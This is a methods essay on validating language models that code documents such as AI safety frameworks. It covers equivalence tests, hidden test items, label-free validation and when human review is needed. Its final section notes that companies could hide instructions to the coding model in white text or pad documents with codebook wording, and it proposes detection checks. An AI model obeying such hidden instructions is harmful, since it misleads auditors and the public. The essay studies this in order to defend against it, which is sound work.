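The models passed on all three scales, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. On respect for groups, about 90% of the speeches had the middle score. A program that gave every speech that score without reading it would also pass, with an AC1 of about 0.95 when compared with a coder who used the middle score 90% of the time. The auditor should always run such a dummy coder through a planned test, and choose a different measure if the dummy passes.

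The result also depends on which person serves as the reference. Liu, the lead coder, wrote the codebook. With the other coder as the reference, the models' agreement on counterarguments was 0.28 higher than the agreement between the two people, so the models would have failed the equivalence test because their agreement was too high.

Liu defends the upper limit because unusually high agreement could mean that the models are gaming the scale or giving almost everything the same score. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, prefer non-inferiority because an equivalence test can reject a model that is more reliable than a typical person. Their argument is better for audits, because an auditor can check for overuse of one score directly, by comparing how often people and models assign it, without penalizing a model for high reliability.

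Omar and colleagues' test needs at least three human codes per text, but the same people don't have to code every text. It repeatedly swaps one human code for the model's and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, disagreement (1 minus alpha) may rise by at most 10%, so if three people have an alpha of 0.80, alpha must be at least 0.78 after the swaps. An earlier test, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), compares the model with each person and approves the model if it wins at least half of the comparisons.

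Omar and colleagues tried their test on 201 combinations of model and dataset. The models passed in 35% with the default prompt and 47% with each model's best prompt. Some of that gain may be luck, since picking the best of several prompts gives a model several chances to pass. About 100 texts were often enough, but a sample that size would include only about five cases of a code that appears in 5% of texts, so an auditor would need more texts for rare codes.

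Under both approaches, a model can pass by matching unreliable human coders. Omar and colleagues recommend their test wherever human agreement is at least 0.2, far below the 0.667 that content analysts require for even tentative conclusions. Auditors should set a minimum for human agreement as well as a margin for the model.

### Hidden test items

A coder that passes validation can become less accurate later. Of the assignments Datla and colleagues gave their annotators, 5% were hidden test items whose answers were already settled. A drop in agreement with those answers would show that an annotator had become careless or started to read a rule differently.

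These were tests of people, but they suit models too. A frozen model doesn't get tired, but its provider may still change it, or a software update may cut off the end of each passage. If 5% of 2,000 assignments are test items, the auditor has 100 of them. If the model normally gets 95 right, a fall to 85 would stand out. In a batch with only 20 test items, the same decline would be a fall from 19 to 17, which could easily be chance, so the auditor should combine results from several batches. Including extra examples of rare codes and of passages that nearly qualify makes the test more sensitive.

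Having the model recode the same items can show that its coding has changed, but it can't show that new documents are harder to code. To detect that, people have to code a few random passages from each new batch without seeing the model's codes. A planned change of model requires overlap coding, in which the old and new models code the same passages.

### Validation without human labels

Hansen proposes a way to validate a model without any human codes. Human coders can be inconsistent, biased or tired, and good ones are expensive. The idea is that if a label captures what matters in a text, a model should be able to write similar texts from the label:

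1. The model labels a passage, for example as "negative" in sentiment.
2. The model writes 100 new passages from that label and a short description of the original's topic, style and length.
3. A program measures how similar the new passages are to the original in meaning.
4. The label fails if the original is less similar to them than a passage written from that label would normally be.

The result counts only if the model, when labeling the passages it has written, assigns the intended label at least 90% of the time. Passages written from different labels must also differ in meaning.

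Hansen tried this on 200 sentences from financial news. Where human annotators had fully agreed, the method accepted 82% of the model's labels, and 92% matched the human ones. Where they had agreed less, it accepted 68%, and 65% matched. The method also accepted every "negative" label the model gave to a sentence people had labeled neutral. Hansen suggests that the model detected financial implications that people missed. It is equally possible that the method accepted wrong labels, and nobody can tell which is true without a trusted standard.

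The main objection is that a model can pass by being consistently wrong. Hansen concedes that this would happen if the model reversed two labels when reading and reversed them again when writing, but considers it highly unlikely. A complete reversal is indeed unlikely, but a model could easily draw the boundary between two labels in the wrong place. For example, it might classify "we intend to arrange outside testing" as a binding commitment. If asked to write binding commitments, it would produce similar sentences and then label them as binding, so its labels would match the request but still be wrong.

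The condition that labels must differ offers little protection. Hansen measures the similarity between passages written from two labels, then compares it with a threshold based on more passages written from the same two labels. The labels therefore pass about 95% of the time, however alike their passages are. In one case, passages written as "negative" and "mostly negative" were more similar to each other (0.639) than the original was to passages with its own label (0.620), and the labels still passed.

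The other condition is more useful. When Hansen asked the model for "mostly negative" passages and then had it label them, it chose "mostly negative" only 5% to 7% of the time for two of the texts, so it was not applying the label consistently. An auditor could easily test a scale like SaferAI's this way before the pilot. If a model doesn't label commitments "partially addressed" when it has just written them to fit that label, the definition probably needs work. Passing would show only that the model is consistent, so people would still have to check that it applies the label as intended.

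### Matching human review to the use

The amount of human work should depend on what a wrong code could do.

| Use | Main danger | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory map | Researchers pursue a gap that does not exist | Validate each code, and search the documents by hand before publishing a gap |
| Published ranking | Errors differ between companies and change their order | Estimate errors for each company, and have people code every score that could change the order |
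| Legal finding | One wrong code harms one company or excuses it | Have a qualified person read the complete documents and make the decision |

Good average accuracy is often enough for describing a set of documents as a whole. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.72 between a model and people on 350 cases, and concludes that the labels can support an analysis of how common each category is. Limiting the labels to that use is sensible, because a kappa of 0.72 leaves many individual codes in doubt. Liu likewise uses the scores to describe a collection of speeches, not to judge individual speakers.

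An audit that ranks companies needs more validation. When two companies' scores are as close as Meta's and Google DeepMind's in SaferAI's study, the auditor would need to have people code both frameworks in full or else report a tie. The reviewers should choose their own scores before they see the model's.

For a legal finding, a model can still help by locating relevant passages and searching for contrary ones. The person making the decision needs to know how often the model misses such passages, so it should be validated even when it assigns no codes. The company should also have a chance to point out text that both the model and the reader overlooked.

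### When companies write for the coder

A validation tests the model on documents that companies wrote before they knew how a model would code them. Once an auditor publishes a ranking and its criteria, companies have a reason to write text that scores well, so the validation results may not hold for later documents.

A company that replaces "we may consider outside testing" with "we will arrange outside testing" has made a stronger promise, which can be what the auditor wants. If a law such as California's SB 53 makes the company answerable for its own framework, the new wording also carries a legal risk, which discourages empty promises.

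Other changes would raise the score without changing the commitment. A company could copy the codebook's vocabulary into headings, repeat a vague aim in several places, or move a waiver into a document the audit doesn't cover. It could also hide instructions to the model in white text that human readers would not see.

A model's error rate can rise even when the model stays the same, because the documents it codes can change. Suppose a model wrongly marks as commitments 20% of near misses (passages that almost qualify) and 1% of other passages that contain no commitment. If near misses grow from 10% to 30% of all passages without a commitment from one year to the next, the model's error rate on those passages rises from 2.9% to 6.7%. An auditor who still used last year's error rate to correct the model's counts would credit companies with too many commitments.

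Keeping the codebook secret would make this harder, but it would also stop companies from challenging their grades and outsiders from repeating the work. A better compromise is to publish the codebook in advance and release the exact prompt after the coding. The hidden test items should stay private for as long as the auditor uses them.

One simple check is to have a program compare the text it extracts from a PDF with the text visible on the page and flag anything hidden. The auditor can also have someone rewrite a sample of high-scoring clauses in plain language, keeping every duty and exception, and have the model code both versions. If the plain versions score lower, the original wording is raising the scores. People should also code the passages that companies have changed since the criteria came out, because the old validation is least likely to hold for them.
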